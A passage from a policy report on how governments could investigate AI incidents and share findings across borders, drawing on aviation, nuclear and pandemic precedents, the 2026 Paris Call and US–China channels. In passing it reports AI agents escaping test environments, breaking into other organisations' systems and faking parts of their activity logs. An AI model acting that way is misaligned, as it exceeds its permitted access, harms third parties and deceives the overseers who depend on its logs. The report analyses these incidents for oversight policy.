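
The European Commission may soon test the opposite approach, in which the investigator can also punish. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

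Unlike the voluntary inquiries, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the models itself. However, its investigators have to establish whether a company broke the AI Act. Two of OpenAI's teams failed to talk to each other, which may be the most useful lesson of the affair but may not breach any article of the act. The companies' lawyers can also argue that the act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority, and months of argument about that would produce no safety lessons.

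The act also requires the Commission to show a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. This is fair to the company, but it slows the process and encourages engineers who give evidence to speak through lawyers.

Other developers' reports to the AI Office in 2027 will be better evidence of the investigations' effect than the size of any fine. If the reports become shorter and later, the investigations have probably made developers less open. Fuller reports could mean that fear of punishment is improving reporting. The comparison with earlier years will be rough because incidents differ from year to year. The Commission could reduce the risk of discouraging openness by having separate staff write a technical account of the causes, and by publishing it whether or not the case ends in a fine.

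### How many investigators an office needs

The cost of investigating depends mainly on how many cases the office takes up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it receives 1,000 reports a year and investigates 5% of them, and that each investigation occupies four people for three months:

1,000 × 5% × 4 people × 3 months = 600 months, or 50 staff-years

This estimate leaves out triage, lawyers, managers and computer support. If reading and scoring a report takes half a day, and a person works 220 days a year, triage adds about two staff-years. The next table varies the share of reports investigated, then shows the effect of a broader reporting threshold that brings in ten times as many reports.

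| Reports a year | Share investigated | Investigations | Staff-years on investigations | Staff-years on triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 200 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 500 | 23 |

The office can manage a broad reporting threshold as long as it doesn't promise to investigate a fixed share of the reports it receives. With 10,000 reports and 50 investigations, the extra work is about 21 staff-years of reading. If a law required the office to investigate every twentieth report, its workload would be ten times as large as before, mostly from studying trivial events.

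The full staff-year assumed for each hypothetical AI investigation can be checked against the NTSB's workload. If the NTSB's 416 staff worked only on its domestic cases, each case would get less than four months of one person's time on average. The NTSB can work with so little time per case because most of its cases are small.

An AI office could do the same. Of its 50 cases, it might have four people investigate each of five for six months, and one person investigate each of the other 45 for a month. That would take about 14 staff-years instead of 50. A case that looks small in its first month may turn out to be serious, so the lone investigator must be able to ask for more people without first proving that something is badly wrong.

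### Making recommendations and checking repairs

A useful recommendation states who should do what, by when, and how to check that they did it. "Improve communication between teams" specifies none of these. A better recommendation would be "By 1 March, send every report of unexpected agent activity to one named safety officer, who must approve any restart", because a reviewer could check it by asking to see the approvals.

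Recipients may ignore even good recommendations, particularly where no regulator backs the office. A public list of open recommendations, with the date and the company's reply, costs almost nothing and lets journalists, customers and insurers ask about them. The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors, who could also check the list each year if the companies let them.

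The best time to insist on a repair is just before the developer wants to do something, such as continue a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) can continue. Its guidelines for those documents cover investigating misalignment incidents. A government could require the document to list every open recommendation and show the evidence that each repair works. For a behaviour that appears in 8% of runs, that would mean at least dozens of reruns in which it doesn't appear.

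Investigators should return some months later and test the fix themselves, because companies reorganise, and a safeguard that one team installed may be lost when another team builds a new test environment.

### Publication or secrecy

Investigators should publish most of their findings so that evaluation firms, universities and small developers can learn from them. Outsiders can then also correct the findings or fill in vague parts, as researchers did with OpenAI's account of its agents on government websites.

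A detailed report can help attackers. If AI agents escaped through a flaw in common software, a report published before the repair would show criminals where to look. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish, and an office could use a similar limit. It would name the kind of failure at once, give the details privately to those who can fix it, and publish the rest when the repair is ready or the time runs out. Because secrecy without an expiry date tends to last well beyond the danger, an official who wanted more time would have to ask for it in writing.

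A few details should stay secret permanently, such as working instructions for making a weapon or the exact prompts that produced them. A newer concern is that published reports may end up in the training data of later models, which could learn from them how investigators caught earlier agents. It is hard to say how much this matters, since the general methods are already public, but the office can leave out a monitor's precise settings without making its account of the accident less useful.

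Companies will also ask for secrecy because they fear lawsuits. That is a poor reason to withhold facts from the people an agent has harmed, who may not know they were harmed. A law that bars the investigators' analysis from suits for damages addresses part of this fear, but it binds only the courts of the country that passes it. If an Australian office published its analysis of an American company's accident, Australian law could not stop a plaintiff from offering that analysis as evidence in a California court.

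## Sharing incident information among allies and through international bodies

An office that sends its findings abroad loses some control over how courts and agencies there use them. It will often have to send them anyway, because the people an AI agent harms may live in a different country from the people running it. For example, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal and tried to break into the website of Canada's national archives. The office can reduce the risk by giving each recipient only what it needs, which might be a short warning right away, a long technical report months later or a few statistics once a year.

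### Warnings, technical accounts and statistics

| | Urgent warning | Full technical account | Anonymised statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Owners of systems at risk, developers with the same setup, duty officers abroad | Investigators, testing institutes, engineers who can repair the fault | Legislators, researchers, insurers |
| How soon | Within hours | Weeks to months, with interim findings earlier | Every quarter or year |
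| What it contains | Signs to look for, what to do now, what nobody knows yet | Logs, model version, causes, and how certain each cause is | Counts by type, severity and cause |
| Main risk | False alarms | Exposing company secrets, or showing others how to repeat the harm | Identifying a company by accident |

A government that sends all three together will wait until the slowest is ready, much as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal. A warning doesn't need to name the company or explain the cause, so lawyers have much less to check before it goes out.

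Statistics are less urgent but hard to anonymise when there are so few frontier developers. Several countries could pool their figures and publish a number only when it covers, say, at least five companies. The benefit would be limited because most of the leading models come from the United States and China, as Schwab and colleagues note.

Pooling also risks counting incidents twice. Suppose the United States records ten intrusions, Australia four and Canada three. The records add up to 17, but if American developers had already reported five of the seven foreign cases, there were only 12 intrusions. To avoid this, countries would need to use a single shared reference number for each incident.

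### How countries share an air accident investigation

Civil aviation has the most complete rules for investigating an accident that involves several countries. They are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains them. An investigation works roughly like this:

1. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, unless it hands the job to another. If the aircraft came down in international waters, the country that registered it leads.
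2. The lead country quickly notifies the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. For all but the smallest aircraft, it also notifies ICAO.
3. Each of those countries may send a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. Representatives can visit the site, examine the wreckage and see the evidence, but can't reveal findings without the lead country's consent.
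4. A country whose citizens died may send an expert with narrower rights.
5. The lead country sends out a preliminary report within 30 days.
6. It later sends the other participants a draft of the final report. They have 60 days to comment, and the lead country must either amend the draft or, if they wish, attach their comments.
7. The final report is public, and should appear within 12 months if possible. If it is late, the lead country publishes a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

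The annex limits the purpose of the investigation to preventing accidents, so the investigation does not assign blame. Any country that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to say what it will do about it.

The crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 shows how well international cooperation on air accidents works and where it fails. Ethiopia led the investigation, French specialists read the flight recorders, and American investigators took part because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days, without waiting for the investigation's findings, and Ethiopia published its preliminary report within the 30-day deadline. The final report took until December 2022. The American and French investigators complained that Ethiopia had not properly included their comments, and published them separately. ICAO can't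 fine a country for breaking its rules, so the investigators could do little more than publish their disagreement.

### How nuclear plants share lessons

Nuclear power has separate systems for technical reporting and public communication. Technical reports go into the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run together. A plant's operator first reports an event to its national regulator, as domestic law requires. A national coordinator selects the events that other countries could learn from and writes up what happened, why, and what the plant changed. Only participating countries and others with authorised access can read these reports. Their coordinators pass the lessons on to regulators and operators at home, and every few years the two agencies publish a general summary for the public.

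The restriction lets a coordinator report an embarrassing maintenance failure without it appearing in the newspapers. However, the coordinator decides what to send, and outsiders cannot check what is missing. Operators have a separate private channel, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which they founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster. Its members exchange event reports and send teams to inspect each other's plants.

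Officials use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale to tell the public how severe an event is. The scale runs from 0 to 7, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Officials consider the harm to people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed. Because failed protections count even if nothing leaks, officials can also rate near misses. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain is rated level 3 because it knocked out safety systems, although it released no radioactivity outside the plant.

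The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale is poorly suited to emergency warnings because early ratings can understate an accident's severity. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, raised it to 5 six days later, and raised it to 7 only after a month. Governments rely on other arrangements for emergencies, including a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents.

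### What these systems have that AI lacks

| Feature | Condition it depends on | Situation in AI | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country of the accident leads | A visible crash site | One agent can act in several countries from a server in another | The country of whoever ran the agent leads |
| The registering country leads if nobody else can | A registration mark on every aircraft | Agents have no nationality | The developer's home country leads |
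| Investigators hold the evidence | Wreckage that they can seize | Logs and models stay with the developer | Preservation orders at a foreign office's request |
| The regulator hears about events | A licensed operator at a fixed site | Anyone can run an open-weight model | Reports from victims and cloud companies |
| Operators share lessons frankly | Plants in different countries rarely compete | Frontier developers compete worldwide | Accounts that leave out training methods |
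| One severity scale | Measurable radiation and known safety layers | No common unit of harm | Levels based on what the agent did |

The first row matters most. If Annex 13 had applied to the Medicare intrusion, Australia would have led the investigation, but nearly all the useful evidence was in OpenAI's records. In aviation, the countries where the aircraft was built and where its operator is based must give the lead country the relevant information they hold. No equivalent duty exists for AI, so Australia would have had to rely on OpenAI to share its records voluntarily.

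Competition is a less obvious obstacle to sharing incident information. A full account of how training led a model to misbehave could help a rival developer build a better model, whereas a power station operator in Sweden loses nothing if one in Korea learns from its broken valve.

AI does resemble aviation in one respect, because the same few types of aircraft and the same leading AI models are used all over the world. A fault found in one country therefore matters to the others.

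### The OECD's format and the network of AI institutes

The OECD published its common reporting format in 2025. It has 29 fields, including the date, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Only a few fields are compulsory, and countries can add their own.

A common form makes reports easier to combine, but governments could still report different events because their legal definitions differ. California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterpart in EU law, according to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite. The OECD also can't compel anyone to use its format. The format would be most useful if each country kept its own legal definition and added the OECD's categories before sending a report abroad.

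Nine countries and the EU launched a network of government AI testing bodies in November 2024. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare test methods and run joint exercises, for instance to see whether they get the same result from the same model in different languages.

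These people are well suited to reading a technical account because they know how to rerun a test and many of them know each other. They are less suited to receiving an urgent warning at night. The Australian institute heard about the Medicare intrusion nine days after its own government did, so a foreign counterpart relying on it would also have heard late. Members could start by exchanging the names and phone numbers of each country's duty officers, whichever agency employs them.

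### Sharing between companies

The Frontier Model Forum runs a channel through which its member companies exchange safety information. In its slides for NIST's May workshop, the Forum distinguishes this from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, while a report usually goes one way, from a company to an authority. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

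It also warns governments against designing information sharing that accidentally triggers reporting duties. If an engineer at one developer mentioned a strange test result to an engineer at another, and that conversation started a legal deadline for both companies, their lawyers would soon stop such conversations. The opposite risk is that a company tells its competitors about a serious incident instead of telling the government. A law can avoid both problems by making the duty to report depend on the event, regardless of whom the company has told.

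Information from the Forum doesn't automatically reach foreign governments, universities or hospitals. An AI incident office could ask the Forum to forward any warning that affects people outside its member companies, with the source's name removed.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November 2026, most of them by video, to agree on a declaration about AI safety. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), in the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, commits its signers to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They want to build rapid alerts on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

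The declaration's wording is more cautious about how this would work. The signers "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information on serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what its scope could be. So no signer has promised to send a specific alert to a specific office by a set deadline. The declaration covers "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm, which is a wider scope than that of most laws now in force. US agencies also adopted the term "AI control incident" in October, although the United States didn't sign the declaration.

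The list of signers has changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian list has ten companies and the Dutch list has nine, omitting Sakana AI. Both include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

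Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, though the two agreed on their own incident channel in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that Google and Meta did not sign either, and that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration is too weak. Australia isn't on either list, even though it had the clearest reason to want faster warnings.

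These gaps limit what the alerts could achieve. Canada now has a general promise from OpenAI and Anthropic, but none from the government that both companies are most likely to tell first. Whether an incident involving Gemini was reported would depend on Google. The signers could still make the promise useful on their own by naming one contact per country, agreeing on a short list of events that call for an alert, and testing the arrangement twice a year with a simulated incident. The World Internet Conference study, whose researchers include people from Chinese and British institutions, also recommends coordinated incident reporting and joint responses, so the idea has support beyond the signers.

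### The UN Secretary-General's call for a framework

Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, António Guterres made a much larger request. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another.

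The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). That is true, but aviation also has Annex 13, under which investigators deliberately leave accountability to others. A UN framework would need both accountability and investigations that don't assign blame, preferably in separate bodies.

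A year is very little time for a treaty, and Guterres won't be in office to press for one. He leaves at the end of December, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica. The British think tank Chatham House, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, expects meaningful global coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only if governments can build on existing institutions. The incidents of 2026 crossed many borders but did little damage.

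Many countries have no AI incident office, no testing institute and no ally that would brief them. The UN could take two smaller steps sooner to help them. It already has two AI bodies: a scientific panel, which is supposed to give every country the same evidence, and a Global Dialogue, in which every country has a voice. The panel could publish yearly incident statistics, and the UN could keep a public list of whom to call in each country. Neither step would require governments to agree on who may build which AI systems.

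### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The best recent example of sharing between allies concerns a hazard. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had been testing unreleased models. The news spread in stages:

1. The companies told the US government, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.
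2. The US government told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) through classified channels.
3. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.
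4. On 3 December, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He wouldn't say which algorithms it affected.
5. On 5 December, the companies identified themselves as the source. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

The vague warning protected the secret and still let everyone else act. The new post-quantum standards are public and don't share the weaknesses, so a bank in Kenya could begin switching without knowing what was wrong with its old system. Such a warning works only if a remedy already exists. It would have been almost useless if an agent had escaped through a flaw in common software that had not been fixed.

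Public communication went worse. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. It was unclear whether the US announcement two days later referred to the same research (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also told operators to remove several encryption methods without saying whether anyone had weakened them. Whitehouse cleared up the main confusion the next day by saying the new discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's paper (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

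*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how, by then, even cybersecurity experts were struggling to judge how serious the threat was, and the prices of bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies were falling sharply. A sentence in the American announcement saying that it was unrelated to Monday's paper might have prevented much of this. Attackers would have learned very little from it, since a British official said the same thing a day later.

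The allies also gave people different timetables. The NCSC kept its existing target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, while the two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Some of the difference is reasonable, because the NSA was addressing military and classified networks and the NCSC the whole country. But a hospital manager reading the news that week would have struggled to tell which date applied.

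An ally that receives only a summary of an assessment can't check it. Whitehouse said the discovery was valid, which suggests that British experts saw enough to judge for themselves, though he referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. It isn't publicly known which other governments received a private briefing.

Anthropic handled its other cryptographic findings of 2026 more openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July, describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company showed the HAWK attack to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it. An AI incident office could adopt the same test, under which it should publish the details if doing so would not endanger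 systems that people rely on today.

### Permission to pass on company secrets

The United States and the United Kingdom had classified channels for sharing information long before they needed them for AI. But a new AI office in a civilian ministry may have no legal way to give foreign governments information that it received from a company in confidence.

Existing laws differ in what information they let governments share and with whom. In the United States, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. The EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, but only those that have signed an agreement to protect it. California's SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments.

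A law for a new office could set different rules for warnings and full technical accounts. The office should be free to send a warning abroad at once, without the company's consent, as long as it leaves out any secret that the recipient doesn't need. Before sending a full account, the office could give the company five working days to point out trade secrets, but the office would make the final decision. The reporting form could also ask in advance for permission to share information abroad, and many companies would probably agree if the form named the countries that would receive it.

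### Limits on onward sharing

Computer security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol to label the information they send. Red information is only for the individuals who receive it. Amber information can go to people in the recipient's organisation, and to its clients, if they need it to protect themselves. Green information can go to the wider security community, and clear information can go to anyone. The labels are quick to apply and easy to understand, but they are a convention, and a recipient who ignores one usually risks, at most, losing access to future reports.

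Intelligence agencies follow a stricter custom that requires the recipient to ask the sender's permission before passing anything on. That would be too slow if the recipient discovered at midnight that an AI accident had put a hospital at risk. An agreement between AI offices should let the recipient warn anyone in danger immediately and tell the sender at the same time.

The agreement should also bar recipients from using the information to fine the company that reported the incident, help a domestic competitor or attack someone else's computers. The ban on attacks is the hardest to check, and an office inside an intelligence agency will have more trouble convincing others that it will comply.

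Countries would need legislation to keep a foreign office's analysis from being used in lawsuits for damages, because an agreement between two offices doesn't bind a judge. Each country would have to extend the protection it gives its own investigators' analysis to reports from other countries' offices.

### Who speaks when several countries are affected

Suppose an American developer's AI agent damages hospital records in Canada, Norway and Japan on the same night. All three governments will have to tell patients something by morning, but the American investigators will know the most about the cause.

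The simplest rule would let each government describe what happened on its own territory whenever it likes, but let only the country leading the investigation announce findings about the cause. The country whose organisation ran the agent would normally lead, because its courts can order that organisation to hand over logs. That country should confirm within a day that it will lead. If it refuses or doesn't answer, the affected countries can choose a leader from among themselves, though they may have to manage without the logs.

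This rule would often put the US government in charge of explaining accidents at American companies that it also wants to succeed. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, said on 5 December that cooperation between these companies and the government was essential to "America's commercial leadership", as Caputo and colleagues report. Affected countries would have good reason to worry that the official account of the cause might be too lenient. They should therefore have the right to send a representative, see the evidence and have their objections printed with the final report, as affected countries do in aviation under Annex 13. The dispute over the Ethiopian crash showed that a lead country may ignore its duty to print objections, so the agreement should also let affected countries publish their objections themselves.

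## Why rival states hold back incident information

When the United States learned in 2026 of weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, it briefed Britain through classified channels. There is no public sign that it briefed China, although Chinese banks and ministries may well use the same methods. The likely reason is that a government with detailed knowledge of the weaknesses might be able to read other people's messages until everyone has replaced the old cryptography.

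Most AI accidents are less dangerous to describe than that, and the United States and China agreed in September on an incident channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But having a channel does not give officials a reason to use it. Before warning a rival, an official has to consider what the message reveals, who will read it, and what the rival might do to the company or country that admits a fault.

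### What a report gives away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways in which working with a rival on AI safety can backfire:

- It can make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, because some safety methods also improve a model's performance.
- It can help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It can expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure.
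- It can give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

They considered how far these risks apply to four kinds of technical work.

| Kind of work | What a rival might gain | Difficulty of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as shared definitions and good practice | Little, since both sides mostly write down what they already know | Lower |
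| Verification, or ways to confirm a claim about an AI system | A look at hardware and security systems, or a chance to rig the checking tool | Lower |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | Resources to reuse or tamper with, and details of national systems | Higher |
| Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do | Techniques for getting more out of a model, and access to the model itself | Higher |

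Sharing evaluations is risky because a tester looking for a model's most dangerous abilities has to draw out its best performance. For example, telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A tester who shares a better prompting technique with a rival may help the rival improve its own models.

Bucknall and colleagues list incident standards under protocols, so agreeing on what an "AI incident" is should be fairly safe. They don't assess completed incident reports, some parts of which are riskier to share. The date and type of event reveal little. The rival would want to verify any statement that the agents have stopped. The instructions, tools and logs resemble an evaluation, because they show what the model can do and how somebody got it to do it. Engineers trying to prevent a repeat need these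 details most, but they are also the most useful details for a rival developer trying to build a more capable agent.

The danger is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI has published a good deal about how its agents broke into Hugging Face, including how they pooled their work, and it presumably judged that competitors would gain little from this. Other accidents may be less harmless to describe, but governments can ask whether the developer would be willing to publish the same facts in a month.

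### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Anthropic and the research organisation METR had a similar problem within one country. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 staff interviews and had access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

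Outsiders can't check this conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

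That is a plausible reason, since a competitor who knew where Anthropic's research was stuck would know where to assign its own staff. But a company that is allowed to redact secrets can also redact embarrassing information, and outsiders can't tell which it has removed. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can change between a private and a public version (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's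 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

A foreign government would especially want to know whether a model had crossed a warning threshold. If a company withholds this much from readers in its own country, a rival government should expect to learn far less than they do.

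METR secured the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. A warning to a rival government could carry a similar note, such as "We have left out how the agents got in, and our advice depends on it," so that the recipient would at least know what to ask about.

### Warnings that help the other side's spies

American AI companies are often relatively new and have little experience of being targeted by sophisticated spies, according to Lohn's (2026) testimony to a US commission that advises Congress on China. A report on how one developer's test network failed could therefore help a spy break into another developer's network, if that network has the same fault and its developer has not yet heard about it.

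A warning also reveals what the sender can detect. If the United States told China that an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory was inside an American network, Chinese officials would learn that the Americans had spotted it and roughly how long that took. This could help China's hackers get into the network unnoticed next time. An intelligence agency might prefer to watch the agent quietly, even while it did some damage.

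This suspicion extends to informal talks among academics and retired officials. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), American officials allege that China sends spies to these talks, while participants say the talks build understanding and prepare the way for formal ones. The talks could serve that purpose even if spies attend.

China has its own worries about American technology. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that Alibaba banned internal use of Claude after China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in the Anthropic model. If an American agency then sent Beijing a small program for finding escaped AI agents, Chinese engineers would have to analyze its code before they dared to run it, while the agents continued to operate.

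### Claims that are hard to check

An honest government would report after an accident that its AI agent had acted without instructions, but a dishonest one would make the same claim after an attack. The victim can tell from its own logs what the agent did, but not whether anybody told it to. The evidence for that is in the developer's records, which the reporting government has the most reason to keep private.

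A government may also pass on false information by mistake. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so a warning based on those logs might have been wrong even if everyone involved was honest. Allies usually forgive an error that is corrected two days later, but a rival may decide that the original message was a lie.

False warnings could also be deliberate. A state might invent a dangerous flaw in a common training method to make its rival stop work for a month, or send an alarming message to see who answers and how fast. No such case involving AI is publicly known, but an official who receives a warning has to allow for the possibility. Experts then have to investigate, and the delay makes even a true warning less useful.

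Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification a good area for rivals to work on together. A check can often confirm a single claim without exposing anything else, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution. But few such checks exist for AI. Mathematical methods can prove that software behaves as specified, but Bucknall and colleagues describe them as severely underdeveloped for language models and complex agents. For now, a government can mainly compare a rival's account with its own logs, which works only when the agent has already reached that government's networks.

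### The travel bans after South Africa reported Omicron

South Africa reported a new variant of the coronavirus to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 24 November 2021, and its scientists described the variant publicly the next day. That evening Britain announced that it would suspend flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. On 26 November WHO named the variant Omicron, and the United States announced restrictions on travellers from eight southern African countries. South Africa's government complained that it was being penalised for having laboratories good enough to find the variant.

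Dutch officials then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported the variant. Neither Britain nor the United States imposed a comparable ban on the Netherlands. The American restrictions lasted until the end of December, when Omicron was already spreading widely in the United States.

The governments that closed their borders knew very little about the variant and wanted time to prepare, not to punish anyone. The bans may have given them a few days, but hotels and airlines in South Africa still lost their Christmas visitors. A health minister elsewhere could reasonably have concluded that it would be better to let another country report first. Nobody has shown that any country withheld news of a later variant for this reason, and it would be difficult to show.

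South Africa was doing roughly what international law required. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, a government has 48 hours to assess a worrying event. It must notify WHO within another 24 hours if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes:

- Could the event seriously affect public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Could it spread to other countries?
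- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, the prospect of a travel ban counts as a reason to report an outbreak. The regulations also limit other countries' responses, which should be based on science and go no further than necessary. Governments that significantly disrupt travel must give WHO their reasons. WHO can ask a government to reconsider but can't penalize it. In November 2021 it advised against blanket travel bans, and governments imposed them anyway.

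AI has no equivalent of this duty, which applies to rivals as well as allies. It also has no equivalent of WHO's power to act on a rumour from another source by asking the country concerned to confirm or deny it, normally within 24 hours. That power gives a government less reason to stay silent, because WHO may ask about the event anyway.

An AI laboratory would probably get less sympathy than South Africa did, because it would have caused the accident it reported, whereas South African scientists had only found the variant. Its country might also face sanctions that the other side already wanted. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 US agencies formally accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, which China called "groundless".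 Xiao reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. If one of these companies admitted that its agent had got into an American hospital's computer systems, the admission would greatly strengthen the case for sanctions.

An American company would instead worry that China could ban its products, as Alibaba banned Claude internally, and that a warning sent to Beijing might later appear in an American lawsuit.

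### Facts that companies hold and laws that keep them secret

A government can't disclose incidents it doesn't know about. Private companies run nearly all of the leading models, and Lim and Kok list their absence as one of the gaps in the proposed US–China alert system. Many Chinese companies must report security incidents within hours, but the US task force can't demand a company's logs. If similar accidents happened in both countries, the Chinese government might therefore know about its own within a day, while the US government was still waiting to hear from a developer. Chinese officials could easily mistake the US government's silence for concealment.

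Companies also have a commercial reason to object to their government sending warnings abroad. An American developer that reports a fault to its own government might accept the report being shared with Britain's testing institute. It would be much less willing to have it shared with a Chinese ministry, which might pass it to a Chinese competitor.

The law may forbid officials from sharing information even when they want to. An American official, for example, would need permission to tell China that a model had passed the classified threshold for hacking ability. US export controls can also require a licence to send technical information to a foreign official. Published information is generally exempt from these controls, so issuing a public warning may be legally simpler than telling one rival in private. A 2026 order under the same controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's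 Fable 5, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). While such an order applies, foreign investigators can't rerun the model to check an American account of an accident.

Chinese law is stricter about software flaws. Since September 2021, companies have had two days to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry, and nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory whose agent escaped through such a flaw could give the details to the American company that wrote the software, but not to an American incident office. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in the widely used software Log4j and reported it to the foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because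 the company had not promptly told the ministry.

A narrow exception could solve part of this problem. American export rules on hacking tools already exempt some exchanges of information about software flaws and cyber incidents. Each country could write a similar exception for warnings about AI incidents, but a legislature that sees the other country as a threat will be slow to pass one.

### Disagreements about what counts as harm

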